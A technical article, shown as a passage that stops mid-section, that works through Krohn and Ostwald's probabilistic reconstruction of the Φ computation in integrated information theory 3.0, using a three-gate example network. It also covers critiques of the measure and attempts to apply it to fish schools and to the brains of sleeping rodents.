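# Krohn and Ostwald's Formal Reconstruction of the Φ Computation in Integrated Information Theory 3.0

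## What the paper restates, and the probabilities it starts from

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi began publishing in 2004. Its central calculation starts from a description of how the parts of a physical system affect one another from one moment to the next. It produces a number, Φmax ("phi max"), which the theory equates with how conscious the system is, and a set of probability distributions, which the theory equates with what the experience is like. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi published the third version of the calculation, known as IIT 3.0, in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014). Stephan Krohn and Dirk Ostwald rewrote it in the ordinary notation of probability theory in *Computing integrated information* (2017), and found several places where the 2014 version leaves a choice open.

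### IIT 3.0 in outline

Oizumi and colleagues start from axioms, which are features they take to be self-evident in any experience. They turn each axiom into a postulate, an assumption about what a physical system must be like to have experience. The computation of Φ is based on four of these postulates.

Composition means that elements (neurons, say, or logic gates) count singly and in every combination, so a system of three elements has seven candidate "mechanisms": three single elements, three pairs and the whole. Information means that a mechanism matters only if its present state narrows down the system's possible previous and next states. Integration adds that dividing the mechanism into two independent parts must remove some of this narrowing. The size of the loss is φ ("small phi"). Exclusion allows each mechanism one cause and one effect, the ones with the largest φ. Oizumi and colleagues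 motivate this postulate with a neuron that has a few strong synapses and many weak ones. Any combination of synapses could count as the cause of its firing, and so could all the synapses plus some stray cosmic rays. Exclusion admits only the cause whose removal would make the most difference.

A mechanism that passes these tests for both the past and the future is a "concept". The same requirements apply to the whole system. One cuts the system, measures how much of its set of concepts the cut destroys, and calls the result Φ ("capital phi"). Among overlapping sets of elements, only the one with the largest Φ counts as conscious, and its Φ is called Φmax.

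Krohn and Ostwald claim that every step in calculating Φ needs only a joint probability distribution over the system's states at two adjacent times, and that every operation on this distribution consists of summing out variables or multiplying factors. Even the "virtual elements" of IIT 3.0, extra copies of an input that keep its targets from being correlated, reduce to such products once the joint distribution is fixed. As a check, Krohn and Ostwald recomputed the main worked example of the 2014 paper and obtained the same φ values. They do not argue for or against the identity between Φ and consciousness.

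### The system model and the example network

Let $X_t$ be the state of a system of $D$ elements at time $t$, and $x_{t,i}$ the state of element $i$. The model rests on three assumptions. The next state depends only on the present one and not on the earlier history (the first-order Markov property). The rule that links them is the same at every time step. And the elements are independent of one another once the previous state is given, so that they influence each other only across a time step, never within one:

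$$p(X_t \mid X_{t-1}) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} p(x_{t,i} \mid X_{t-1})$$

These are the transition probabilities. To get a joint distribution from them one also needs a distribution over the previous state, and IIT 3.0 uses the uniform one, $p_u$, which gives every state the same weight. With $x$ for the previous state and $y$ for the present one, the joint distribution is

$$p_{ce}(x, y) = p_u(x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

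The subscript stands for "cause-effect". The uniform factor is not an estimate of how often the system visits each state. It represents an experimenter who sets the system to every possible state equally often. Dividing the joint distribution by the total probability of the present state gives the backward probabilities, which say where that state is likely to have come from:

$$p_c(x \mid y) = \frac{p_{ce}(x, y)}{\sum_{x'} p_{ce}(x', y)}$$

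Krohn and Ostwald's example is a network of three logic gates. Element a is on if b or c was on at the previous step (OR), b is on if a and c were both on (AND), and c is on if exactly one of a and b was on (XOR). They analyze the state (1,0,0), in which a is on and b and c are off. Since the gates are deterministic, each previous state has one successor, and the joint distribution assigns probability 1/8 to each of eight pairs of previous and current states and zero to the other 56.

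| Previous state (a,b,c) | Next state (a,b,c) | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) | 1/8 |
| (1,0,0) | (0,0,1) | 1/8 |
| (0,1,0) | (1,0,1) | 1/8 |
| (1,1,0) | (1,0,0) | 1/8 |
| (0,0,1) | (1,0,0) | 1/8 |
| (1,0,1) | (1,1,1) | 1/8 |
| (0,1,1) | (1,0,1) | 1/8 |
| (1,1,1) | (1,1,0) | 1/8 |

The state (1,0,0) appears twice in the middle column, after (1,1,0) and after (0,0,1). Its total probability is 2/8, so each predecessor has a backward probability of 1/2. This even split depends on the uniform distribution as much as on the gates. If (1,1,0) had been twice as likely beforehand as (0,0,1), the backward probabilities would have been 2/3 and 1/3.

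The states (0,1,0) and (0,1,1) never appear in the middle column. For b to come on, a and c must both have been on, and c being on also turns a on, so b can never be on while a is off. For these states, the denominator of the backward formula is zero and the entry is undefined. This does not affect the analysis of (1,0,0), but if someone forced the network into (0,1,1) from outside, the formula would yield no distribution over causes.

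The computation also needs a measure of the distance between two distributions. Krohn and Ostwald write their definitions for any such measure, then follow Oizumi and colleagues in adopting the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth spread over the possible states, the distance is the least total work, amount moved times distance carried, needed to turn one pile into the other. For example, element a of the network has two states. When nothing is known about its inputs, it is off with probability 1/4 and on with probability 3/4. If b is known to be off, a depends only on c, and each state has probability 1/2. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving 1/4 of the probability from "on" to "off", a distance of 1, so the earth mover's distance is 0.25. When a state covers several elements, the distance between two states is the number of elements in which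 they differ (the Hamming distance), so moving probability from (0,0) to (1,1) takes twice as much work as moving the same amount to (0,1). Oizumi and colleagues wanted this property because a change in two elements should, from the system's own point of view, make more of a difference than a change in one.

### Interventions and observed frequencies

The transition probabilities of three logic gates follow from their wiring, but those of a brain have to be measured. Oizumi and colleagues obtain them by intervention, putting the system into each of its possible states and recording the next state. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this gives $p(X_t \mid do(X_{t-1}=x))$, the distribution of the next state after forcing the present state to be $x$. The frequencies in a recording instead give $p(X_t \mid X_{t-1}=x)$, the distribution of the next state when $x$ arose by itself.

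An undisturbed system may never visit most of its states. If the example network starts in (1,0,0), it goes to (0,0,1) and then alternates between the two forever. An observer could fill in only two of the table's eight rows. The observer would also conclude that (1,0,0) always comes from (0,0,1), but the calculation requires two predecessors with equal probability. Krohn and Ostwald point out that no starting state leads this network through all eight states.

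Longer recordings do not remove the other difficulty, confounding. Suppose that a hidden source emits a random bit at every step, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Element A displays the bit one step later, and element B displays the same bit two steps later. Neither element influences the other. But in the recording, B always equals the previous value of A, so the estimated probability that B is on after A was on is 1. If an experimenter forces A on, B is still on only half the time. The estimated matrix thus contains a perfect connection from A to B that does not exist. An analyst could not detect the error from the recording, because the observed pair satisfies both the Markov property and the independence assumption.

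Krohn and Ostwald's position on this changed considerably in eight months. The first preprint, *Computing Integrated Information* (Krohn and Ostwald, 2016), extended Φ to continuous linear Gaussian systems, a class of model suited to experimental recordings. In its abstract, they offered "the prospect of computing integrated information from experimental data" and counted it as an advantage that the new formulation did not need virtual elements. They revised the preprint in March 2017 and published the journal article later that year.

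Krohn and Ostwald are more cautious in the published article than in the first preprint. They identify the do-operator as the source of the probabilities in IIT 3.0, leave out the Gaussian systems, and note that a continuous variable would have to be perturbed into infinitely many states. For the derivation, they assume that the causal structure is known. They still think their formulation could "in principle" be applied to data through a model estimated from recordings, but they grant that the result matches IIT 3.0 only if the estimated distribution "adequately captures the causal structure of the system". This condition seems right, but it is demanding. They mention several methods for inferring causal effects without intervening, but the best established, Pearl's back-door and front-door adjustments, require a known graph of what causes what, which is much of what the estimate was supposed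 to provide. For unknown graphs, they cite research still in progress.

Later studies have mostly used observed frequencies. Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues (2020), in *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory*, used IIT 3.0 to measure how far a school of fish acts as a unit, without making any claim about the school's consciousness. They filmed schools of two to five ayu, a Japanese food fish, for 10 to 15 minutes each, making four recordings of schools of three and three of each other size. Each fish was an element, and it counted as ON when another fish was within a set distance and inside its assumed field of view. A third criterion, turning rate, had no effect at the setting used for the main results. The team assumed every fish was connected to every other and to itself, and computed Φ with PyPhi, the standard software for the theory.

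Schools of two and three fish had a higher mean Φ with an all-round field of view than with a small blind spot, while schools of four and five had a higher mean Φ with the blind spot. For three fish, mean Φ was 0.112 with the all-round view and 0.030 with the blind spot; for four, it was 0.124 and 0.517. Two conventional measures of shared and transferred information did not show this reversal.

Niizato and colleagues describe no intervention on the fish; they took the probabilities from the filmed sequence of states. This matters because, when they set the coupling between simulated fish to zero as a control, Φ stayed above zero and grew with the size of the school, although they had expected it to vanish. They suspect that the coding is partly responsible. If one fish is close to another, the other is close to it, so with an all-round view a single fish can never be ON alone. In a school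 of two, the elements therefore always share the same state, which conflicts with the assumption that they are independent given the previous state. Some of the Φ in the real schools may have the same origin. The break between schools of three and four fish is harder to explain this way, since it did not appear in the simulated schools under the same coding.

Onoda (2026), in *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, came closer to the theory's intended subject by computing Φ from brain recordings. People often lose consciousness in NREM (non-rapid-eye-movement) sleep, whereas vivid dreams are typical of REM sleep, and IIT predicts a lower Φ in NREM sleep. Onoda reanalysed existing recordings from the visual cortex of 19 mice and the frontal cortex of 11 rats. Onoda divided the neurons into four groups, by cortical layer or at random, and scored a group 1 if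 any neuron in it fired within a short time window, which gives 16 possible states. Onoda then counted the transitions between states, divided each count by its row total, and computed Φ from the resulting 16 × 16 matrix, using the formulas of the theory's later version, IIT 4.0.

In the mice, with layers as elements and a window of 50 milliseconds, Φ was lower in NREM sleep than in waking (P = .03). But the neurons also fire less in NREM sleep, and the difference was no longer significant after Onoda deleted spikes at random to equalise the firing rates. In the rats, Φ remained lower in NREM than in REM sleep after the same correction (P = .004), while the difference from waking was marginal (P = .049 before adjustment for multiple comparisons). Onoda counted only spontaneous transitions, without stimulating the neurons. Onoda acknowledges that the recordings leave out the thalamus, which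 exchanges signals with the cortex and is an obvious candidate for the hidden source in the example of A and B. The rat data are evidence that a quantity built like Φ falls in NREM sleep, but they do not establish whether a matrix obtained by intervention would give the same values.

A few months earlier, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) argued in *Integrated information theory* that researchers have so far computed only proxies for the theory's measures, not approximations to them, and that nobody has computed Φ for a real physical system.

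### Systems other than logic gates

Barrett and Mediano (2019) use Krohn and Ostwald's joint distribution in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined for general physical systems* to argue that even unlimited interventions would not be enough for many systems. Their premise is that IIT treats Φ as a fundamental physical quantity, comparable to mass or charge. If so, the formula must give an answer for every system and leave no choices to the observer. They find that the formula fails in three ways.

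The uniform distribution over past states exists only if the set of states is finite or at least bounded. A neuron's membrane voltage has no precise limits, and one cannot spread probability evenly over an unbounded line. Barrett and Mediano argue that observed frequencies cannot replace the uniform distribution, because the system's statistics might change as soon as the recording stops, and because any other distribution would depend on information the observer happens to have.

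The Markov assumption fails too. Suppose a quantity S moves up or down by 1 at random at each step, and an element is on whenever S exceeds some threshold. The element stays on with probability 1/2 if S is just above the threshold, and with certainty if S is any higher. Its transition probability therefore depends on the distribution of S, which can't be assumed uniform because S is unbounded. Barrett and Mediano cite evidence that brain activity is non-Markovian at many levels, from the electroencephalogram down to currents through membrane channels. IIT takes the maximum of Φ over all "grainings" (ways of dividing a system into elements, states and time steps), so they say a single non-Markovian graining leaves Φ undefined. A defender of the theory could restrict the maximum to Markovian grainings, though it is not obvious which axiom would justify this.

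The remaining problem is how to measure the distance between states. For binary elements, IIT 3.0 counts the elements that differ, but elements with more than two states allow several reasonable rules. If two neurons go from (0,0) to (3,4) spikes, the distance is 7 if we add the differences, 5 in a straight line, and 4 if we count only the largest difference. The earth mover's distance depends on the rule chosen. Barrett and Mediano consider this the hardest of the three problems to fix, because any formula for intrinsic information needs some way to compare a system with its parts.

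These objections don't affect the three-gate network, which is binary, finite and Markovian. They count against the claim that Φ applies to all physical systems, and Barrett and colleagues maintain in 2026 that the measure is still not well defined for real systems.

A formal treatment can fix more or less of the theory. Tegmark's *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) left the ingredients open and classified 420 combinations of five ways of factorising, twelve choices of distributions to compare and seven measures of difference. Only a handful of these meet a few reasonable requirements. Kleiner and Tull's *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (2020) is more abstract still, and defines a general theory that includes IIT 3.0 and a quantum version as special cases. Krohn and Ostwald's treatment is the least general of the three, because they restate a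 single version and keep most of its ingredients, but a reader can follow it by hand from a truth table to a value of Φ.

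## From the joint distribution to a concept: repertoires, partitions and φ

The calculation starts with a mechanism, a set of elements in a definite present state, and a purview, a set of past or future elements that the mechanism may constrain. The mechanism's state implies a probability distribution over the purview's states, called the cause repertoire for a past purview and the effect repertoire for a future one. A mechanism's φ depends on how much these distributions change when one cuts the mechanism and purview apart.

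### Effect and cause repertoires

To compute an effect repertoire, Krohn and Ostwald take one purview element at a time. They sum the joint distribution over everything except that element and the mechanism, condition on the mechanism's state $m_t$, and multiply the results (Equation 25 of the published article):

$$p_e(Z_{t+1} \mid m_t) = \prod_i p(z_{t+1,i} \mid m_t)$$

Here $Z$ is the purview and $z_i$ are its elements. The joint distribution covers the steps $t-1$ and $t$, but it also applies to $t$ and $t+1$ because the network follows the same rule at every step.

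For the mechanism a=1 and the next state of all three elements, nothing is known about the current states of b and c, so each is taken to be on with probability 1/2. In the next state, a is on with probability 3/4, and b and c are each on with probability 1/2. Multiplying these probabilities gives 3/16 for each of the four next states with a on and 1/16 for each of the four with a off. PyPhi's documentation page *IIT 3.0 Paper (2014)*, which recomputes the 2014 article's examples, lists the same numbers. Conditioning the joint distribution directly on a=1 instead gives four next states a probability of 1/4 each and the rest zero.

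For a cause repertoire, Krohn and Ostwald take one mechanism element at a time, find the distribution over past purview states that it implies, and again multiply (Equation 27, which carries the subscript e on its left side by mistake):

$$p_c(Z_{t-1} \mid m_t) = \frac{1}{K}\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(Z_{t-1} \mid m_{t,i})$$

The constant $K$ is the sum of the product over all past purview states, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The table shows this calculation for the mechanism (a=1, b=0) and the past states of a and b. The last column shows the result of conditioning directly on a=1 and b=0.

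| Past (a,b) | Given a=1 | Given b=0 | Product | Renormalised | Direct conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 2/9 | 1/4 |
| (0,1) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 1/2 |
| (1,0) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 1/9 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/18 | 2/9 | 1/4 |

The products sum to 1/4, so they need renormalising. Krohn and Ostwald give a general test (Equation 28), by which renormalising is necessary if the probability of the mechanism's state differs from the product of its elements' separate probabilities. Here, a=1 and b=0 occur together with probability 1/2, while the separate probabilities multiply to 9/16. Effect repertoires never need renormalising, and neither does the cause repertoire of a single element.

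As a test for Equation 27, however, the condition is too narrow. In this network a and c are statistically independent, and a=1 and c=0 occur together with probability 3/8, exactly 3/4 times 1/2. The test therefore calls for no correction, yet the product over the past states of a and b again sums to 1/4. The reason is visible if one rewrites each factor with Bayes' rule:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(Z_{t-1} \mid m_{t,i}) = p(Z_{t-1})^n \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(m_{t,i} \mid Z_{t-1})}{p(m_{t,i})}$$

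The distribution over past states enters once for each mechanism element, when it should enter only once overall. With four equally likely past states and two elements, the extra factor is 1/4. Dividing by $K$ whenever the mechanism has more than one element is safest, since it changes nothing if the sum is already one. Krohn and Ostwald's φ is correct for the pair {b,c}, which is also independent, so their code presumably divides there too.

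The surplus factor is harmless only because the uniform distribution makes it the same for every past state. Replacing the uniform distribution with observed frequencies would count those frequencies twice for a pair and three times for a triple, and dividing by $K$ would not correct the error.

### Virtual elements as factorization

The two right-hand columns of the table differ most for the past state (1,0), in which a was on and b was off. Given that past state, c must have been on for a to be on now, but off for b to be off now. Since c cannot have been both, direct conditioning rules the state out.

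IIT 3.0 requires the renormalised product, 2/9, 4/9, 1/9 and 2/9. Element c lies outside the purview but feeds both a and b, and the correlation it produces between them should not count as something the mechanism specifies about their past. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *PyPhi*, give this reason for requiring every input from outside to carry independent noise. Oizumi and colleagues do this by replacing c with two copies, called virtual elements, one feeding a and the other feeding b, and setting each copy on or off at random.

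We can check the result by counting. The two copies have four possible settings. If the past state of a and b was (0,0), two of the four settings lead to a=1 and b=0. For (0,1) all four do, for (1,0) one does, and for (1,1) two do. Dividing each count by the total, nine, gives the renormalised column.

Krohn and Ostwald argue that this agreement is general. An input always comes from the previous time step, so a virtual copy has a fixed place in the two-step joint distribution. The copy has the same possible states as the original and the same uniform distribution over them. The calculation always ends by summing over the copies, which leaves one factor per target element, and these factors can be obtained from the original joint distribution without any copies. Krohn and Ostwald therefore call virtualization "identical" to factorization, given the joint distribution. Mayner and colleagues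 likewise note that, with their formulas, the software does not have to build virtual nodes.

This removes a construction from the theory but keeps the assumption behind it. The joint distribution is enough to compute both columns of the table, but it gives no reason to prefer either. The instruction to multiply separate factors comes from IIT's view of what should be attributed to a mechanism. *Upper bounds for integrated information* (2024) still follows the 2014 version in assuming that the elements of an effect purview are conditionally independent, although it uses a newer measure to compare the resulting distributions.

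### Cutting a mechanism from its purview

Integration requires a comparison between a repertoire and what remains of it after a cut. Krohn and Ostwald put the elements of the mechanism and the purview into one set, divide this set into two parts, and treat the parts as independent. Their own illustration divides the six variables of the three-gate network as follows:

- past a, past b, present b and present c
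- past c and present a

The cut keeps the influence of a and b on the next states of b and c, as well as the influence of c on a. It removes the influence of b on a and of c on b. Within each part, the later elements must again be independent of one another given the earlier ones, so each later element gets its own factor:

$$p(a_{t-1}, b_{t-1}, b_t)\; p(a_{t-1}, b_{t-1}, c_t)\; p(c_{t-1}, a_t)$$

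Some cuts leave a part with no earlier or no later elements. Equation 31 lists seven cases, which reduce to four if the labels 1 and 2 are interchangeable. In the table, $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the earlier elements in parts 1 and 2, $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the later elements, and $l$ is a single later element.

| Contents of the parts | Factorised expression |
|---|---|
| Both have earlier and later elements | $\prod_{l \in L_1} p(l, E_1) \prod_{l \in L_2} p(l, E_2)$ |
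| Part 1 has only later elements, part 2 has both kinds | $\prod_{l \in L_1} p(l) \prod_{l \in L_2} p(l, E_2)$ |
| Part 1 has only earlier elements, part 2 has both kinds | $p(E_1) \prod_{l \in L_2} p(l, E_2)$ |
| Part 1 has all the earlier elements, part 2 all the later ones | $p(E_1) \prod_{l \in L_2} p(l)$ |

Although Krohn and Ostwald call the expression a joint distribution, it need not sum to one. In their illustration the past states of a and b appear in two factors, and the sum over all 64 combinations of past and present states is 1/4. The expression is an intermediate step. Dividing it by $p(a_{t-1}, b_{t-1})^2\, p(c_{t-1})$ gives the partitioned effect repertoire, which is a proper distribution:

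$$p(b_t \mid a_{t-1}, b_{t-1})\; p(c_t \mid a_{t-1}, b_{t-1})\; p(a_t \mid c_{t-1})$$

Dividing it by $p(a_t)\,p(b_t)\,p(c_t)$ gives the partitioned cause repertoire, up to renormalisation:

$$p(a_{t-1}, b_{t-1} \mid b_t)\; p(a_{t-1}, b_{t-1} \mid c_t)\; p(c_{t-1} \mid a_t)$$

For the present state (1,0,0), the intact cause repertoire assigns probability 1/2 to each of the past states (0,0,1) and (1,1,0). After the cut, the probabilities are 2/9 for (0,0,0), 4/9 for (0,0,1), 1/9 for (1,1,0) and 2/9 for (1,1,1). The earth mover's distance between the two repertoires is 11/18, or about 0.61.

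The case rule also accounts for a convention that IIT 3.0 needs for empty sets. Suppose the mechanism is a, the purview is past c, and the cut separates them. In Oizumi and colleagues' notation, this gives the probability of c given nothing times the probability of nothing given a, and one has to stipulate that the first equals $p(c_{t-1})$ and the second equals 1. Krohn and Ostwald instead use the expression in the last row of the table, $p(c_{t-1})\,p(a_t)$. Dividing it by $p(a_t)$ leaves $p(c_{t-1})$ without any stipulation about empty sets.

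### From a partition to φ

A single cut says little about integration, because almost any repertoire changes if one cuts it badly enough. IIT 3.0 therefore uses the cut that changes the repertoire least, the minimum information partition. For a mechanism $m$ and purview $Z$, with $i$ running over all partitions,

$$\varphi_c(m,Z) = \min_i D\big(p_c \,\|\, p_c^{(i)}\big), \qquad \varphi_e(m,Z) = \min_i D\big(p_e \,\|\, p_e^{(i)}\big)$$

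where $D$ is the earth mover's distance and the superscript marks the partitioned repertoire. The next step takes the largest value over all purviews, separately for causes and effects, and the last step keeps the smaller of the two:

$$\varphi(m) = \min\Big\{\max_Z \varphi_c(m,Z),\; \max_Z \varphi_e(m,Z)\Big\}$$

Oizumi and colleagues justify this last minimum with two limiting cases. An element that receives signals from the system but sends none back carries information about the system's past, but the system has no access to it. An element that sends signals but receives none has the opposite problem. In both cases the minimum is zero, as they want. They concede that other formulas might handle these cases too, but prefer the minimum because it treats each mechanism as a bottleneck between its causes and its effects.

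The simplest worked case is the effect of b=0 on the next state of a. A single mechanism element can be cut from a single purview element in only one way, and this cut changes a's probability of being on from 1/2 to its unconstrained value of 3/4. These are the two distributions from the earlier earth mover's example, so $\varphi_e = 0.25$ for this purview.

The other six purviews give zero because each contains next b or next c, and cutting that element away leaves the effect repertoire unchanged. Element b has no connection to itself. It feeds c, but c is on when exactly one of a and b was on, and with a unknown this has probability 1/2 whatever the state of b. The largest effect value for b=0 is 0.25. The largest value on the cause side is 1/6, so the φ of the mechanism is the smaller of the two, 1/6.

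Partitions also show how the virtual elements keep a shared input from counting as integration. For the mechanism (a=1, b=0) over past a and b, one partition pairs present b with past a, and present a with past b. Given b=0, past a was on with probability 1/3. Given a=1, past b was on with probability 2/3. Multiplying these distributions gives 2/9, 4/9, 1/9 and 2/9, which is exactly the uncut repertoire, so φ for this purview is zero. With direct conditioning for the uncut repertoire, the same partition would have left a distance of 1/6, and none of the other six partitions gives a smaller one. φ would then have been 1/6, entirely because of the shared input c.

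Taking the maximum over purviews changes φ for the largest mechanism, the whole network in state (1,0,0). The least damaging cut changes the repertoire by 0.5 over the full past purview and by 0.25 over the full future purview. Krohn and Ostwald work through both values in an appendix to a preprint of the paper, and PyPhi gives the same ones. The effect value is low because cutting next b off from the mechanism changes little. Next b will certainly be off, but it would be off with probability 3/4 even without the mechanism's input. If the purview contains only next a and next c, every cut removes an input that matters, and the least damaging one changes the repertoire by 0.5. The mechanism's φ is therefore 0.5 rather than 0.25.

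PyPhi's documentation also records a tie over the full past purview. The software finds a different minimum partition from the one in the 2014 article, but both give a distance of 0.5, and the software leaves the choice between them undefined. The tie does not affect φ, which depends only on the size of the smallest distance.

### The six concepts

Krohn and Ostwald repeat the calculation for all seven mechanisms. In the table below, the cause and effect columns give the largest value over all purviews. The last column gives the values that Oizumi and colleagues found and PyPhi reproduces.

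| Mechanism | Cause | Effect | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a=1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| b=0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| c=0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| a=1, b=0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| a=1, c=0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| b=0, c=0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| a=1, b=0, c=0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Six mechanisms have a φ above zero and count as concepts. The pair {a,c} does not, even though its cause value is higher than that of either a or b alone. In this state, a adds nothing to what c already implies about the future, so one can cut a away without changing any effect repertoire. Element b comes on only if both a and c are on, so with c off, b will stay off regardless of a. The next state of a depends on b and c but not on a itself. The next state of c depends on a and b, but with b unknown, the state of a makes no difference to the probabilities. Taken alone, a=1 raises the probability that b comes on from 1/4 to 1/2, but it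 has no such effect in the pair because c is off and b therefore cannot come on.

Krohn and Ostwald wrote their own Matlab code, and its φ values match those in the 2014 article. This is good evidence that they read the definitions correctly, because several plausible misreadings, such as direct conditioning or keeping only the full purview, would change some of the intermediate values. But the match covers only the φ values of one small network in one state, not all the repertoires behind them. For a=1, three different cause repertoires tie at 1/6, and Krohn and Ostwald display a different one from the one Oizumi and colleagues chose.

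## From concepts to Φmax: one-way cuts, subsystems and computing cost

The six concepts describe what individual mechanisms in the network do. Φ measures how much of this set of concepts is lost when one part of the network can no longer influence the rest. Krohn and Ostwald measure this loss differently from Oizumi and colleagues, and get a different value of Φ for the same network in the same state.

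### Two definitions of Φ

Oizumi and colleagues place each concept in a space with one axis for every possible past state and every possible future state, which makes 16 axes for three binary elements. The probabilities in the concept's two repertoires are its coordinates. The space also contains a "null concept", made up of the repertoires one would have without knowing the present state of any element. Conceptual information, CI, is the sum of the concepts' distances from this point, each multiplied by the concept's φ:

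$$CI = \sum_j \varphi_j \big[D(p_{c,j} \,\|\, p_u(X_{t-1})) + D(p_{e,j} \,\|\, p_u(X_{t+1}))\big]$$

Unlike $p_u(X_{t-1})$, the unconstrained future distribution $p_u(X_{t+1})$ is not uniform.

To find Φ, Krohn and Ostwald cut the system, recompute its concepts and measure the distance between the old and new sets with an extended earth mover's distance, which here moves φ between concepts. Each move adds to the distance the amount of φ moved times the distance between the two concepts' repertoires, and any φ left over goes to the null concept. Φ is the smallest distance produced by any cut.

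Each cut removes influence in only one direction. Oizumi and colleagues explain this with the example of a company's executive board. An employee who transcribes recordings of the board's meetings depends on what the board does, but if he can never give it feedback, he is not an integral part of it. Cutting the connections from the employee to the board removes nothing, so the board and employee together have a Φ of zero. A two-way cut would cause a loss because it would also remove the board's influence on the employee.

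Krohn and Ostwald leave out the distances, because tied repertoires can make them ambiguous. In their version, conceptual information is the sum of the φ values (Equation 52), and Φ is the part of this sum that the minimum partition removes (Equation 55):

$$CI = \sum_j \varphi_j, \qquad \Phi = \sum_j \varphi_j - \sum_j \varphi_j^{\text{MIP}}$$

For the state (1,0,0), the minimum partition cuts the connections from a and b to c, which makes c equally likely to be 0 or 1. The table lists the values used in both definitions. When several purviews tie, the table uses the largest, as the IIT software does.

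| Concept | φ | Distance from null (cause + effect) | φ × distance | φ after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a=1 | 1/6 | 1/3 + 1/4 | 7/72 | 1/6 |
| b=0 | 1/6 | 1/3 + 1/4 | 7/72 | 1/6 |
| c=0 | 1/4 | 1/2 + 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| a=1, b=0 | 1/4 | 1/2 + 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| b=0, c=0 | 1/3 | 1/2 + 3/4 | 5/12 | 0 |
| a=1, b=0, c=0 | 1/2 | 3/4 + 5/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.667 | | 2.111 | 0.333 |

After the cut, c has no causes in the network, so no mechanism that includes c can have an irreducible cause. The pair {a,b} is no longer a concept because its irreducible effect was on c. Only the concepts of a and b remain, and Krohn and Ostwald's Φ is 1.667 − 0.333 = 1.333.

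Under the original definition, the concepts of a and b do not move, so they add nothing to the total. The φ of the other four moves to the null concept, and multiplying each φ by the distance it moves gives 1/4 + 1/4 + 5/12 + 1 = 1.917. PyPhi computes the same CI and Φ, and Mayner and colleagues confirm 1.92 as the Φ of the 2014 example. The figure 1.333 is an amount of φ, whereas 1.92 is an amount of φ multiplied by distance, so the two are not comparable and their difference is not a numerical disagreement.

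The simpler measure also distinguishes fewer cuts. The network allows six:

| Connections cut | Remaining concepts | Remaining φ | Loss of φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b → c | a; b | 1/3 | 1.333 |
| c → a, b | a; b | 1/3 | 1.333 |
| b, c → a | c | 1/4 | 1.417 |
| a, c → b | c | 1/4 | 1.417 |
| a → b, c | b | 1/6 | 1.5 |
| b → a, c | a | 1/6 | 1.5 |

The first two cuts tie at 1.333, but not under IIT 3.0, where cutting the connections from c to a and b gives 1.972. After that cut, the states of a and b no longer carry any information about the past state of c, so their cause repertoires change although their φ does not. The tie may explain why a mistake went unnoticed in the March 2017 preprint, since the value is the same for either direction. The preprint describes the minimum partition as cutting the connections from c to a and b, but Krohn and Ostwald factor out the present state of c, which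 removes its inputs. The published article gives the direction correctly.

### The search for the largest Φ

The search for Φmax covers every subsystem of at least two elements. To evaluate a subsystem, Krohn and Ostwald hold the elements outside it in their present state, derive new transition probabilities for the elements inside, and repeat the whole calculation. In the state (1,0,0), the full network has the largest Φ.

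In the state (0,0,0), by contrast, the subsystem {a,c} has a higher Φ than the full network. The full network has four concepts with a total φ of 1, and the minimum partition removes 0.583 of it. In {a,c}, b is held off, so the OR gate a comes on exactly when c was on, and the XOR gate c comes on exactly when a was on. Each element copies the other, so knowing one element's state moves the probability of the other's past or future state from 1/2 to 1. Each element therefore has a φ of 1/2. Cutting either connection destroys both concepts, because one element loses its cause and the other its effect, so Φ is 1. According to the exclusion postulate, only {a,c} counts as conscious in this state, and b is part of the background despite its connections to both.

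However, "holding the outside elements fixed" can mean two things. Oizumi and colleagues fix them at their actual past and current states. Krohn and Ostwald keep them at their present values "regardless of time", and PyPhi now also uses only current states. As a result, recomputing the example from the 2014 paper no longer yields a two-element complex reported there.

The difference matters for the three-gate network too. Suppose it reached (1,0,0) from (1,1,0), so b was on one step earlier. If b is held at its actual past value, a would have turned on regardless of c's state, so a=1 has no cause within {a,c}, and the Φ of this pair is 0.5. If b is held off at both steps, Φ is 1, and the cause repertoire gives a off and c on as the past state, the reverse of what happened. The full network still has the highest Φ in this case, but in a larger system the choice of convention could change which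 elements belong to the complex.

### A check on the cut formulas

Krohn and Ostwald describe their one-way cuts in the same way as Oizumi and colleagues, as adding noise to the connections between a set and the rest of the system. Their formulas remove more. Let $S$ be the chosen set and $R$ the rest. Equation 53, for the inputs to $S$, and Equation 54, for its outputs, amount to

$$p(R_t, S_{t-1}, R_{t-1})\, p(S_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(R_{t-1}, S_t, R_t)\, p(S_{t-1})$$

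The first formula makes the present state of $S$ independent of the entire previous state, including that of $S$ itself, so it removes connections from one member of $S$ to another as well as those from outside. The second formula does the same to the outputs.

The problem cannot appear in the three-gate network. Every cut of three elements leaves a single element on one side, and one can apply the formula to that element. Since no gate connects to itself, all of that element's inputs come from the other side and all its outputs go there. Getting the correct value of 1.333 for this network is therefore no evidence that the formulas hold in general.

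A four-element system shows the difference. Elements a and b copy each other, c and d copy each other, and the two pairs are unconnected. Oizumi and colleagues require Φ to be zero for such a system, since cutting between the pairs removes nothing. But Equation 53, applied to {c,d}, makes c and d independent of each other's past, which destroys both their concepts and lowers the total φ from 2 to 1. No other choice of $S$ lowers the total less, so the formulas, taken literally, give the system a Φ of 1.

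The repair is simple. To cut only the connections from $R$ to $S$, one averages over $R$ in the transition probabilities of the elements of $S$, and leaves everything else alone:

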